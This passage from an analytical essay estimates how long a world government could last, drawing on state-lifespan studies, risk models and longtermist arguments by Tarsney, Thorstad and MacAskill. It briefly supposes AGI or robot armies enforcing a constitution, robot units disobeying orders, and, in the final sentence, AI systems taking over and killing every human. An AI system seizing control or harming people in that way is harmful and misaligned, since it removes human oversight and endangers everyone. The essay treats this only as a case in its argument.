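| Copies, including the capital | All destroyed in the same year | At least one breaks away | Total yearly hazard |
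|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^(−2) | 0 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 10^(−4) | 10^(−7) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 10^(−6) | 2 × 10^(−7) | 1 in 830,000 |
| 4 | 10^(−8) | 3 × 10^(−7) | 1 in 3.2 million |
| 5 | 10^(−10) | 4 × 10^(−7) | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 9 | 10^(−18) | 8 × 10^(−7) | 1 in 1.25 million |

In this example, four copies are best. If the government kept adding copies as it aged, the risk of a breakaway would keep rising, and collapse would be certain. To have a chance of lasting forever, it would also have to make each colony less and less likely to break away.

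The government could instead store its copies as sealed archives, which have no officials or weapons and so cannot rebel. But to restore the government, someone has to find an archive, open it and be willing to obey what is inside. If a rival destroyed the government, that rival may still be in control when the archive is found.

Surviving vacuum decay would require the greatest distances. The copies would have to be so far apart that the expansion of the universe would prevent a bubble that started near one from ever reaching the other. No signal could pass between them either, so they would be separate singletons, and neither could find out whether the other still existed.

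## What past states can and cannot tell us about the yearly probability

No world government has ever existed, so the closest historical evidence comes from states and empires. Historians know roughly when hundreds of them began and ended, and researchers have used these dates to ask whether a state becomes more likely to fall as it ages.

### Two studies of how long states last

In *The Life-Spans of Empires*, Arbesman (2011) found that the lifetimes of empires follow an exponential distribution, the pattern that a constant hazard produces. An empire that had lasted 200 years was no more likely to fall in the next year than one that had lasted 20. The sample contained 42 empires from between 3000 BCE and 600 CE, according to *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024).

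If the probability of collapse is the same every year, it equals one divided by the mean lifetime in years. *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023), an article in the university magazine Resource, gives an average of 200 years, which would mean 0.5% a year. *Contact Inequality* (2020), a paper about how old any alien civilization we meet is likely to be, fits an exponential curve to the lifetimes of past human civilizations and gets a mean of 336 years, or about 0.3% a year. According to the paper, its sample is neither representative nor unbiased.

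With a yearly hazard between 0.3% and 0.5%, an order has a 0.7% to 5% chance of lasting a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting a billion years, it would need a yearly hazard of about one in 1.4 billion, which is four to seven million times lower.

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, got a different result from a larger sample. They used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to calculate how the risk of death changes with age. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) reports that they had two databases, one of 324 states from 2000 BC to AD 1800 and one of 291 polities. In both, the risk of ending rose for about two centuries and then stayed high and roughly constant. Scheffer told Resource that a state's form of government made very little difference to its chances of survival.

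Scheffer and colleagues suggest that states may become more fragile as they age because of growing inequality, environmental damage, increasing complexity or institutions that take wealth from most people for the benefit of a few. If so, older states should recover more slowly from shocks. The Pueblo societies of what is now the south-western United States fit this pattern. They had crises in about AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, and each recovery was slower than the one before. But Scheffer says that nobody has data on recovery speed for most premodern states.

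### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement may come from sample size. Suppose one group of states has a constant yearly hazard of 0.5%, while in a second group the hazard rises steadily from 0.2% at founding to 0.8% at age 200. About 37% of the states in each group reach the age of 200, but 61% of the first group and 70% of the second reach the age of 100. In a sample of 42 empires, about 25 would reach 100 at the first group's rate and about 30 at the second's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a sample of 324 states, the numbers would be about 196 and 228, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

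The larger sample, of 324 states, may undercount short-lived ones. States that fell within a few years left fewer records, and Kemp explains that the MOROS project, which supplied the data, leaves out polities with very uncertain dates and those that depended on a ruler's charisma. A kingdom that fell apart when its founder died might therefore not appear. If many short-lived states are missing, young states will look safer than they were, and some of the apparent ageing may come from the gaps in the data.

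The two studies may also have counted different things as an ending. In MOROS, an ending can be a complete breakdown of government, a new dynasty in China or Rome's change from a republic to an empire. Whether the last two count as collapses in the sense used here depends on which agency we mean. Kemp hopes to separate real collapses from cases where one elite replaced another.

Other studies have found different patterns. Kemp mentions a study of 22 Chinese dynasties whose lifetimes followed a power law, which implies that a dynasty's hazard falls roughly in inverse proportion to its age. *Cliophysics*, a study of political stability in Africa, found that the risk of regime change in some countries followed a U shape, starting high, flattening out and then rising again. *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires* (2026) draws on Benjamin Gompertz's 1825 proposal that the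 human risk of death grows by a fixed proportion with each year of age. If a state aged in that way, and its yearly hazard started at 0.1% and doubled every century, the hazard would pass 50% after 900 years.

The disagreement between Arbesman and Scheffer and colleagues about the first two centuries hardly matters for a very long forecast. On both accounts, an old state's yearly chance of collapse is roughly constant and far too high for the state to last a million years. But we can't learn from either study whether that chance would stay constant for so long, because no state has lasted more than a few thousand years.

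The levelling-off after two centuries may also be misleading. If some states are much weaker than others, the weak ones fall first, and the survivors are mostly strong. The average risk can then level off even though every state is still becoming more fragile.

### An order without rivals

A world government would have no neighbours to invade it, unlike most of the states in these studies. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* gives some idea of how much this might reduce the risk. In its computer model of farming societies in the Old World, 30% of states collapsed from within and rivals annexed the rest. If a world government faced only the internal 30% of a 0.5% yearly risk, its yearly risk would be 0.15%, and it would last about 670 years on average.

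But the model's largest empires did worse than this calculation suggests. They had few rivals strong enough to invade them, yet all eventually collapsed from within, and they did not last much longer than smaller states. In the model, a state's population grows until too many people are competing for elite positions. The first states began with small populations and took around 500 years to reach this point, while their successors began with larger populations and took about 200. The largest empires were safe enough from invasion to survive until this crisis. A world government with a stable population might avoid it.

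A government's apparent strength is also poor evidence that it is safe. *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability* presents a model in which states collapse at the peak of their power. One of its historical examples is the Persian Empire in the fifth century BC. It was the largest empire there had ever been, yet it faced revolts in Babylonia and Egypt early in the reign of Xerxes. Xerxes regained control, however, and the paper acknowledges that its examples are selective.

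A world government would also have to meet a stricter standard than any past state. It would no longer be supreme if it permanently lost a province, whereas Rome could lose one and remain the same state. It would also have jobs that no past state had, such as keeping every laboratory on Earth from making a plague.

On the other hand, a world government could have defences that no past state had, such as an army of robots loyal to a constitution. Scheffer thinks modern technology and economic cooperation may make states more stable, but he warns in a University of Exeter press release that modern societies are not immune to what brought down earlier ones. The historical hazard of 0.3% to 0.5% is therefore only a rough starting point, and we do not know whether a world government's hazard would be higher or lower.

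### Caplan's estimate

Another approach is to ask why particular regimes ended and whether a world government would share their weaknesses. Caplan does this for totalitarian states in "The totalitarian threat", his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008).

Nazi Germany fell because foreign armies defeated it. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their systems changed because their successors wanted something different. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping moved China towards a market economy, and Gorbachev's reforms grew until the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Caplan argues that poverty did not force these changes, since Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions to death.

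Caplan thinks the example of freer countries was probably the most important reason that later leaders of totalitarian states became disillusioned. People in freer countries were visibly richer and happier, and senior totalitarian officials were especially likely to see this first-hand. A totalitarian world government would still have to choose new leaders, but it would have no freer neighbours to disillusion them or overtake it. Caplan suggests that stagnation might even make such a government more secure, because a rule against all change is easier to follow than a rule against dangerous changes.

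The lack of foreign countries could also weaken a regime. Caplan cites George Orwell's argument that totalitarian states need enemies to keep their supporters enthusiastic. Ordinary authoritarian governments would gain less than totalitarian ones from having no neighbours. Many of them offer reasonable prosperity, so their officials find the outside world less demoralizing.

Caplan puts the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand at 5%. He lowers this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raises it to 25% if it falls to one. Given cheap and accurate genetic tests for personality, his estimate is 3% if parents remain free to make their own choices and 10% if governments regulate the technology extensively. He admits that all these numbers involve guesswork.

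His 25% figure is the chance that a single world state becomes totalitarian *and* then lasts a thousand years. This implies that a world state, once totalitarian, has at least a 25% chance of lasting that long, so its average yearly hazard is at most about 0.14%. That is lower than the hazard of past states, but it could still be two million times too high for an even chance of lasting a billion years.

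Caplan also has little evidence. He says that the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc basically counts as one observation. In the terms used here, the changes after Stalin and Mao died were value drift, because the Communist Party stayed in power both times. Of the three regimes, only Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union collapsed, and foreign armies defeated Nazi Germany. That leaves the Soviet Union as the only case in which the example of freer neighbours may have helped to bring down a totalitarian great power.

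### What a clean record can show

If a world government did form, we could start to learn about its hazard directly. With a constant yearly hazard p, its chance of lasting N years without collapsing is about e^(−pN). This chance falls to 5% when pN is about 3 (the natural logarithm of 20) and is lower for any higher p, so statisticians use 3/N as a 95% upper limit on p.

After a thousand years, the limit is 0.3%, about the hazard of past civilizations. The government would have to last three billion years to bring the limit down to one in a billion, and about 4.3 billion years, nearly the present age of the Earth, to bring it down to the hazard that gives an even chance of lasting another billion years. The limits on natural extinction described earlier rest on similar reasoning and have the same weakness, though they start from a record of 200,000 years.

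The true hazard could be far below the limit, but we can't determine that from the record, because a government with a yearly hazard of one in a million is almost as likely to last a thousand years as a strict singleton.

We could learn faster by watching many governments at once. A million independent planets with the same kind of government would provide three billion years of experience in three thousand years, but a single world government would take three billion years to provide as much.

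Choosing a record because it is long makes it even less informative. If 324 states each had a yearly hazard of 0.5%, about two of them would last a thousand years by luck. Someone who applied the 3/N rule to either one would wrongly conclude that its hazard was below 0.3%.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Since no record could be long enough, anyone who claims that a government has a tiny hazard has to rely on an argument, for example about how its computers store their instructions. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such an argument gives the probability of a disaster only if the argument is sound. If X is a collapse this year and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

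P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose engineers design a world government and calculate that its yearly hazard is 10^(−12), or one in a trillion. You think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that their argument has a serious flaw. If it does, you think the yearly hazard is also one in a thousand, somewhat lower than for past states. Then

P(X) = 10^(−12) × 0.999 + 10^(−3) × 10^(−3) ≈ 10^(−6)

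The probability is about one in a million, a million times higher than the engineers' figure. Ord and colleagues make the same two assumptions about a report that claims a risk of 10^(−9), and they also get about one in a million. Lowering the claimed risk by a factor of a thousand has almost no effect on the result, because nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

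That is the risk in the first year. Over a longer period, we have to average the survival probabilities, because a flaw in the design would be there every year. The government has a 99.9% chance of lasting a billion years if the engineers are right and practically none if they are wrong, which gives an overall chance of 99.8%. But if the chance of a serious flaw is one in ten, the government's chance of lasting that long is only about 90%, and it would still be about 90% with a design whose hazard is 10^(−15).

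One in a thousand may be too optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In one sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. An argument about a future world government would probably be less reliable than most of these papers, because nobody could test it on a real one.

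Even careful arguments about physics have gone wrong. Physicists estimated, before a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York started up, that the risk of it destroying the Earth by producing a dangerous kind of matter was less than 2 × 10^(−9) per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they calculated. The argument did contain a gap. It relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, but observers on any surviving planet would find that their planet had survived, however dangerous their universe was. Tegmark and Bostrom noticed this after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected limit was lower, at 10^(−12) per year, but it depends on a complex model of how planets form.

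Some estimates are much smaller than that. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano said in a talk that the probability of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider was less than 10^(−40). That may be right if the physics behind it is right, but no one can be nearly that sure of the physics.

Ord and colleagues distinguish possible errors in the theory, the model and the calculations. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was incomplete, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the Earth. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory but left one reaction out of their model. They expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but it was 15 megatons.

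The AGI stored in seven copies in the earlier example could fail in the same ways. Its calculated risk of failure was one in 80 billion over a billion years, but that figure holds only if the copies fail independently. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance that they share a fatal fault would be 80 million times the calculated risk.

Ord and colleagues argue that when a risk estimate is already extremely low, almost any other value would be higher. They are replying to the objection that a mistake could just as easily mean the true risk is lower. If the engineers' figure of 10^(−12) is wrong, the true hazard can be lower by at most 10^(−12), but it could be higher by a factor of a billion.

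A second argument can help if it doesn't depend on the first. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider used this approach, with three arguments. The first was that any black holes would quickly evaporate. The second covered black holes that didn't evaporate. For the collider's black holes to be dangerous while those made by cosmic rays were harmless, black holes would have to shed their electric charge quickly, and current physics suggests that they couldn't. The third was that any black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed stars that we can still see.

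Independent arguments about a world government would be harder to find. One team might argue that the robots will never disobey the constitution, and another that enough loyal robots will always remain to defeat any that do. If both arguments rely on the same theory of how an AGI keeps its goals, one mistake in that theory could invalidate both.

Ord and colleagues also suggest checking whether an argument correctly predicts smaller, more common failures. If the engineers expect one robot unit to disobey orders every century and five do so in the first decade, their figure of 10^(−12) is almost certainly wrong, and the government can learn this before any collapse. An accurate prediction would be some evidence for their model, but it couldn't rule out a rare fault that affects every unit at once.

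## What the difference changes in a long-run forecast

If we knew that a world government had a one-in-a-million chance of collapsing each year, we could calculate that it had a 37% chance of lasting a million years, but we still would not know what would happen if it fell. Another government might take over within a few centuries, or there might be nobody left to form one. A forecast for a distant date therefore has to treat three questions separately: whether this government still rules, whether any singleton rules, and whether anyone is left.

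### A model with three states

A simple model can answer all three. In this model the world is multipolar (with several independent powers at the top), ruled by a shmingleton, or extinct. Each year, it has a small, constant chance of changing state:

- A multipolar world forms a shmingleton with probability 1 in 1,000.
- A multipolar world goes extinct with probability 1 in 10,000.
- A shmingleton collapses back into a multipolar world with probability 1 in a million.

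These rates are illustrative. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* reports that academic estimates of near-term existential risk generally imply at least 1 in 10,000 a year, so the second rate is at the low end. Nobody has good evidence for the other two.

In any year of a multipolar world, a shmingleton is ten times as likely to form as humanity is to die out. There is therefore a 10 in 11 chance that a shmingleton will form before humanity dies out, and when one does, it takes about 900 years on average. The same odds apply after each shmingleton collapses, because the world is then multipolar again.

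| Years since the first shmingleton formed | It still rules | Some shmingleton rules | Anyone is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.94% | 99.996% |
| 1 million | 37% | 91.2% | 91.3% |
| 10 million | 0.005% | 40% | 40% |
| 100 million | 4 × 10^(−44) | 0.01% | 0.01% |

After a million years, a shmingleton is probably in charge, but probably not the first one. The later ones could have completely different aims from the first. If we knew only that the world would almost certainly have a single ruler, we could say very little about how people would live.

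Let M be the average number of shmingletons. The first adds 1 to the count, and with probability 10/11 the process starts again, so M = 1 + (10/11)M and M = 11. Together they rule for about 11 million years before extinction. The multipolar periods between them add only about 10,000 years.

A multipolar world that could never form a shmingleton would also last 10,000 years on average. In this model, shmingletons delay extinction by interrupting the dangerous periods, but they do not make those periods safer. If each shmingleton had a yearly chance of collapse of one in a billion, on average there would still be 11 of them, but they would rule for 11 billion years in total.

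The model also assumes that the collapse itself never kills everyone. If one in ten collapses killed everyone, the chance that extinction follows a collapse would double to 2 in 11, and the average number of shmingletons would fall to 5.5.

### Absorbing states

Extinction is the only absorbing state in this model, meaning the only state that the world can never leave. The world can reach it from either of the other two states, so extinction is certain in the end, though a long-lived shmingleton can delay it for a very long time.

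A strict singleton would be a second absorbing state. If every singleton in the model is strict, the first one to form lasts forever, and humanity goes extinct only if extinction comes first, which has a 1 in 11 chance. After 10,000 years, the chance that the world is still multipolar is only about 1 in 60,000, so the forecast hardly changes from then on, even over a billion years.

Lowering the yearly hazard from one in a million to zero cuts the chance of eventual extinction from 100% to 9%. But a thousand years after the first singleton forms, the two models' answers to every question in the table still differ by no more than about 0.1 percentage points.

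With a strict singleton, the long-run forecast depends only on how quickly a singleton forms compared with how quickly humanity dies out during the multipolar period. The most pessimistic estimate that Tarsney mentions, by the astronomer Martin Rees, implies an extinction risk of about 0.7% a year. With that figure in the model, humanity would die out before a singleton formed 87% of the time.

Suppose instead that one singleton in ten is strict and the rest are shmingletons. Each time the world is multipolar, it has a 1 in 11 chance of going extinct next and a 1 in 11 chance of forming a strict singleton. Otherwise, it forms a shmingleton and eventually becomes multipolar again. Extinction and a strict singleton are both permanent and equally likely, so the world has an even chance of ending up in a strict singleton. If only one singleton in a hundred is strict, that chance is still 1 in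 11.

These figures assume that each new order has an independent chance of being strict. If physics rules out strict singletons, perhaps because the vacuum can decay, no number of attempts will produce one.

Human extinction might not permanently end intelligent life on Earth, either. Another intelligent species could evolve, or a civilization from elsewhere could settle here. Tarsney thinks we can safely assume that such replacements appear no more than once in a million years on average. This possibility doesn't change a forecast about humanity, but extinction would not be an absorbing state in a forecast about intelligent life.

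### Whether a collapse leaves a more dangerous world

In the model, every collapse returns the world to the same multipolar state. A real collapse might leave it in a worse one, because a lot of dangerous technology could appear while the shmingleton is in charge.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed or moderately harmful ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. We can't put a ball back because we can't un-invent things. His main example of a black ball is a hypothetical nuclear bomb that anybody could make from glass, metal and a battery.

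Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have many different motives, with a few willing to destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

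He argues that very effective policing and strong global governance together could deal with most of these dangers, and that the world could then safely keep developing technology. A shmingleton might provide both. But its scientists could go on drawing balls for a million years, including black ones that do no harm as long as the police watch everybody. If the government fell, people would still know how to make the weapons, and there would be no police watching them.

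After a collapse, there might be little time to restore order. Bostrom estimates that a good surveillance system would take many years to build, while a newly discovered threat could leave only hours or days to respond.

If the yearly extinction risk after a collapse is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000, ten out of eleven collapses lead to extinction, and the average number of shmingletons falls from 11 to 1.1. The chance that anyone is left after a million years falls from 91% to 40%, which is close to the 37% chance that the first shmingleton still rules. Humanity would rarely survive the loss of its government, so the three forecasts nearly coincide.

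But a shmingleton could also leave the world safer. Bostrom recommends delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, and a world government could do this without worrying that a rival would get ahead. If its work on vaccines, shelters and similar defences reduced the later extinction risk to 1 in 100,000 a year, humanity would have a 99% chance of surviving the million years. Some dangers may have no defence, though, and Bostrom suggests that nuclear weapons might be an example.

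The danger also depends on which institutions survive the collapse. Suppose a world government splits into five states, and each keeps its share of the surveillance cameras and police. The states could still catch a lone terrorist with a homemade bomb. But they could not prevent an arms race among themselves, and a technology that gave a decisive advantage to whoever struck first would be very dangerous. Bostrom notes that strong control within states may even have made wars between them worse.

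The hypothesis also doesn't imply that humanity would go extinct in a vulnerable world. Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as killing 15% of the world's population, or cutting the world economy by more than half for over a decade. Humanity could survive many such disasters. Some might reduce the danger for a while by destroying the industries that make the weapons.

Disasters could also make people more willing to accept a new world government. Bostrom expects strong public support for severe security measures after the destruction of a few great cities. If a collapse made both extinction and the formation of a new shmingleton a hundred times more likely per year, a new shmingleton would still come before extinction ten times out of eleven, but the dangerous periods would be shorter.

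### How long the effects of an action last

Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do now depends mainly on how our actions affect the far future. Tarsney tests it against the objection that those effects may fade too quickly to matter.

An action that puts the world in a better state makes a lasting difference only if the world stays in that state and would not have reached it anyway. Tarsney represents both conditions with a single number r, the average number of events per year that cancel the action's effect. If the action saved humanity from extinction, a later extinction would cancel the effect. So would the rise of a new civilization in the world where humanity had died out. The chance that no such event has happened after t years is e^(−rt), the same curve as a shmingleton's chance of survival.

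He compares two ways to spend a million dollars. The first is public health programmes, which he estimates would give people 10,000 extra years of healthy life. He uses that as his unit of value. The second is reducing existential risk over the next thousand years, for which he deliberately assumes a tiny effect. He supposes that all of humanity's work for a thousand years could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that work, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10^(−14).

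In his *steady-state model*, humanity stays on Earth and produces 600,000 units of value a year, about as much as today. Ignoring the date when Earth becomes uninhabitable, the value of the second option is

2 × 10^(−14) × 600,000 / r = 1.2 × 10^(−8) / r

This equals one unit, the value of the health programmes, when r is 1.2 × 10^(−8), or about one in 83 million a year. Reducing existential risk is worth more only if r is lower than that. Even if r were zero, the total would be only six units, because Tarsney stops counting after 500 million years, when the Sun may have made Earth too hot to live on.

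In his *cubic growth model*, humanity starts settling other stars in a thousand years and spreads at a tenth of the speed of light. The settled region is a sphere whose radius grows steadily, so the number of settled stars grows roughly with the cube of time. Most of the value comes late, which makes the result far more sensitive to r. As long as most of the value comes from stars in our galaxy that humanity is still settling, cutting r to a tenth makes the action about ten thousand times as valuable. The break-even rate is 0.000135 a year, or about one in 7,400.

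| Yearly rate of cancelling events (r) | Value if humanity stays on Earth | Value if it settles the stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in a million | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in a billion | 4.7 | 4.4 × 10^15 |

The break-even rates depend heavily on Tarsney's cautious assumptions. If the million dollars raised the chance of survival by one in ten billion, and life on Earth became a hundred times as valuable as it is now, the steady-state break-even rate would be 0.6% a year.

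The right value of r also depends on what the action is meant to achieve. In the three-state model, a clause added to the first shmingleton's constitution lasts at most until the government collapses, so r is at least one in a million. Preventing extinction has a longer-lasting effect, because humanity usually survives a collapse. Once the first shmingleton has formed, the chance that humanity still exists falls at a rate of only about one in 11 million a year. In the steady-state model, a given amount of value therefore matters about 11 times as much if it depends on humanity's survival as it does if it depends on that one government. With a strict singleton, both effects would last forever.

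Tarsney also expects the effects of preventing extinction to last longer than those of reforming institutions or values. People can undo a reform, or achieve it later if the first attempt fails.

Since nobody knows r, he also considers giving a little credence to very low values. He allows at least a one in a thousand chance that humanity will settle the stars and, if it does, at least a one in a thousand chance that r is one in a million or less. Under pessimistic assumptions about everything else, reducing existential risk is still worth at least 47 units. Low rates dominate this average for much the same reason the lowest discount rate dominates Weitzman's.

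But almost all of the 47 units depend on a one-in-a-million possibility, as well as on the tiny chance that the money makes any difference. Tarsney worries that this relies too heavily on expected value, and suggests that it may be reasonable to give less weight to such small probabilities. He tentatively concludes that longtermism is right, but that we should perhaps think in terms of "thousands or millions" of years rather than billions or trillions. Someone who expected only shmingletons with a hazard of about one in a million would have a similar reason to give little weight to a constitution's effects a billion years from now.

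### The time of perils

Thorstad uses a simpler model with a more surprising result. Humanity faces the same extinction risk q in every century, and each century that it survives has value v. If it survives this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is v/q. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by fq, so the cut is worth

fq × v/q = fv

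The risk q cancels out, so halving this century's risk is worth half a century of value whether the risk is 2% or 20%. A higher risk means more danger to remove, but it also means humanity will probably not last long afterwards. Someone very pessimistic about extinction therefore has no more reason to work on preventing it than someone only mildly worried.

To escape this result while keeping v constant, we have to assume that the risk will fall. Many people believe that humanity is in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", and that the danger will drop sharply if we get through it. Thorstad replies that this helps only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. The table below gives the value of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%, measured in centuries like ours.

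| What happens after this century | Value of the cut |
|---|---|
| The risk stays at 20% per century | 0.1 centuries |
| The risk falls to 1% per century at once | 2 centuries |
| It falls to 0.01% per century at once | 200 centuries |
| It falls to 0.01% after ten more centuries at 20% | 22 centuries |
| It falls to 0.01% after fifty more centuries at 20% | 0.1 centuries |
| A strict singleton removes all risk for a billion years | 200,000 centuries |

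A risk of 0.01% per century is about one in a million per year, so the third row shows the result if a shmingleton took over next century and each collapse killed everyone. Making that order strict would increase the value of the cut a thousandfold. If the dangerous period lasted another five thousand years, however, humanity would almost certainly die out before it ended, so how safe the world became afterwards would hardly matter.

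Defenders of the time of perils answer that the alternatives are strange too. Humanity could not have survived for 200,000 years at a risk of 20% per century, so if the risk is that high today, it must have risen recently. It could now stay high or come down again, and staying high isn't obviously more likely. Sceptics reply that several simple patterns, such as a steady rise or rare sudden jumps, would keep the risk high for a long time.

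Technology causes most of the present risk, so such patterns are weak evidence unless we also look at the technologies. Tarsney points out that people a century ago could hardly have imagined most of the risks that worry us now, so future inventions may bring new ones. Settling space would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but it might not protect us from artificial superintelligence and engineered diseases, which are arguably much greater risks.

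Even if the risk falls, it might only return to its old level. Someone who recovers from a dangerous illness usually goes back to an ordinary risk of dying, not one far below it. The longest record that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used implies a natural extinction risk below one in 870,000 a year. At a risk just under that limit, humanity would have a good chance of lasting 100,000 years but almost no chance of lasting a billion.

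Another reply concerns the value of each century. Thorstad doubts that it will stay constant, and he finds that his conclusion still holds if it grows in proportion to time or to the square of time. His critics expect much faster growth. If humanity spread quickly through space and then ran out of room, the value of a century might jump to a billion times today's and stay there. If that happened ten centuries from now, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% would be worth about ten million centuries like ours, even if the risk stayed at 20% forever. Most of the expected value would arrive too early for the constant risk to wipe it out.

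A world government is one way the time of perils might end, though a shmingleton would end it only until the next collapse. That could be enough to meet Thorstad's condition, provided the first shmingleton forms soon. In the three-state model, humanity is in danger for less than 0.1% of the time, so once the first shmingleton has formed, the long-run risk of extinction is about 0.0009% per century.

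### If locked-in orders don't last

Tarsney and Thorstad mostly study extinction, but an institution or a set of values might also last for a very long time. In *Against Maxipok*, a summary of their longer paper *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Assadi argue that people who care about the far future should not attend only to existential risks, which threaten to cause extinction or to permanently destroy most of humanity's potential. "Maxipok" is Bostrom's rule of thumb that we should maximize the probability of an outcome without an existential catastrophe.

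Maxipok would make sense if nearly every possible future were either close to worthless or close to the best possible. MacAskill and Assadi think many futures could fall in between. For example, groups might divide up the stars, and some might use their share well while others waste theirs. A small change in who gets what could then make the future a little better or worse.

But such a change matters in the very long run only if it lasts. The argument in *Beyond Existential Risk* therefore depends on lock-in, which the paper defines as entering, or coming under the pull of, a state that civilization is extremely unlikely ever to leave. The paper considers lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction, and suggests two ways it could happen. An AGI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, or groups could settle different star systems and hold them against much stronger attackers.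 Distance would help the defenders, who could also surround themselves with dust clouds or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted.

MacAskill and Assadi's main example is a choice about world government. In it, terrorists have a 1% chance of killing everyone with biological weapons this century. A strong world government would remove this risk, but its authoritarian rule would make the future 5% less valuable at all later times. Maxipok recommends the government because it lowers existential risk, but they think this is the wrong choice.

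*Beyond Existential Risk* separates the two effects. Let P be the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe and K the average value of the future if humanity avoids one. The total effect of an action is

(P_new − P_old) × K_old + P_new × (K_new − K_old)

If the future without the government has a value of 1, the first part is 0.01 × 1, a gain of 0.01. The second is 1 × (0.95 − 1), a loss of 0.05. Overall, the government makes things worse by 0.04.

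This calculation depends on the words "at all future times". Suppose instead that the world government is a shmingleton that lasts for 10,000 years out of a billion, with every year equally valuable. The loss shrinks from 5% of the future's value to 0.00005%, while the gain from preventing extinction is still 1%, so Maxipok would be right to recommend the government. The original conclusion holds only if the government lasts for at least a fifth of the future, or 200 million years.

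That reversal assumes that the terrorists never return. If the collapse brings back the same 1% risk, the government has only postponed it. Each year then has an expected value of 0.99 without the government, compared with 0.95 under the government and 0.99 after it collapses. The government is again the worse choice, although the loss is now tiny compared with the whole future. In this example, a short-lived world government is therefore worth having only if the danger it suppresses is gone when it falls.

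A shorter lifetime also weakens MacAskill and Assadi's case for working on a wider set of "grand challenges", which they define as events whose surrounding decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. An order that lasted 5,000 years would take up 0.0005% of a billion-year future. Even if it made those years worthless, the loss would be 200 times too small to meet the threshold, unless the order also affected what came afterwards. If humanity later spread through space, the first 5,000 years would make up an even smaller share of the future's value.

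An order that collapses can still affect what follows, because its successors may keep its laws and values. Suppose each shmingleton lasts a million years on average, and each new one has a 90% chance of copying the previous constitution. Leaving extinction aside, the constitution would last about ten million years on average, ten times as long as the average government. To decide whether the choice of constitution is a grand challenge, we would need to know both how often governments fall and how often their successors copy the constitution.

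The division of space would fade gradually rather than all at once. If a thousand groups each held a star system, with an independent one-in-a-million chance of losing it each year, about 370 would still hold their systems after a million years, and probably none would after ten million. On average, the original division would lose its influence as fast as a single shmingleton with the same hazard.

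If political orders never last, fewer things count as existential catastrophes. A totalitarian world government that lasted forever would be an existential catastrophe, but one that fell after 5,000 years might not be, if humanity recovered fully. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that someone who thinks only extinction has permanent effects should follow a narrower rule than Maxipok, which is to maximize the chance that the civilization humans started will survive. That rule would give little reason to prevent AI systems from taking over, even if they killed every human, because the AI systems could carry on the civilization themselves.
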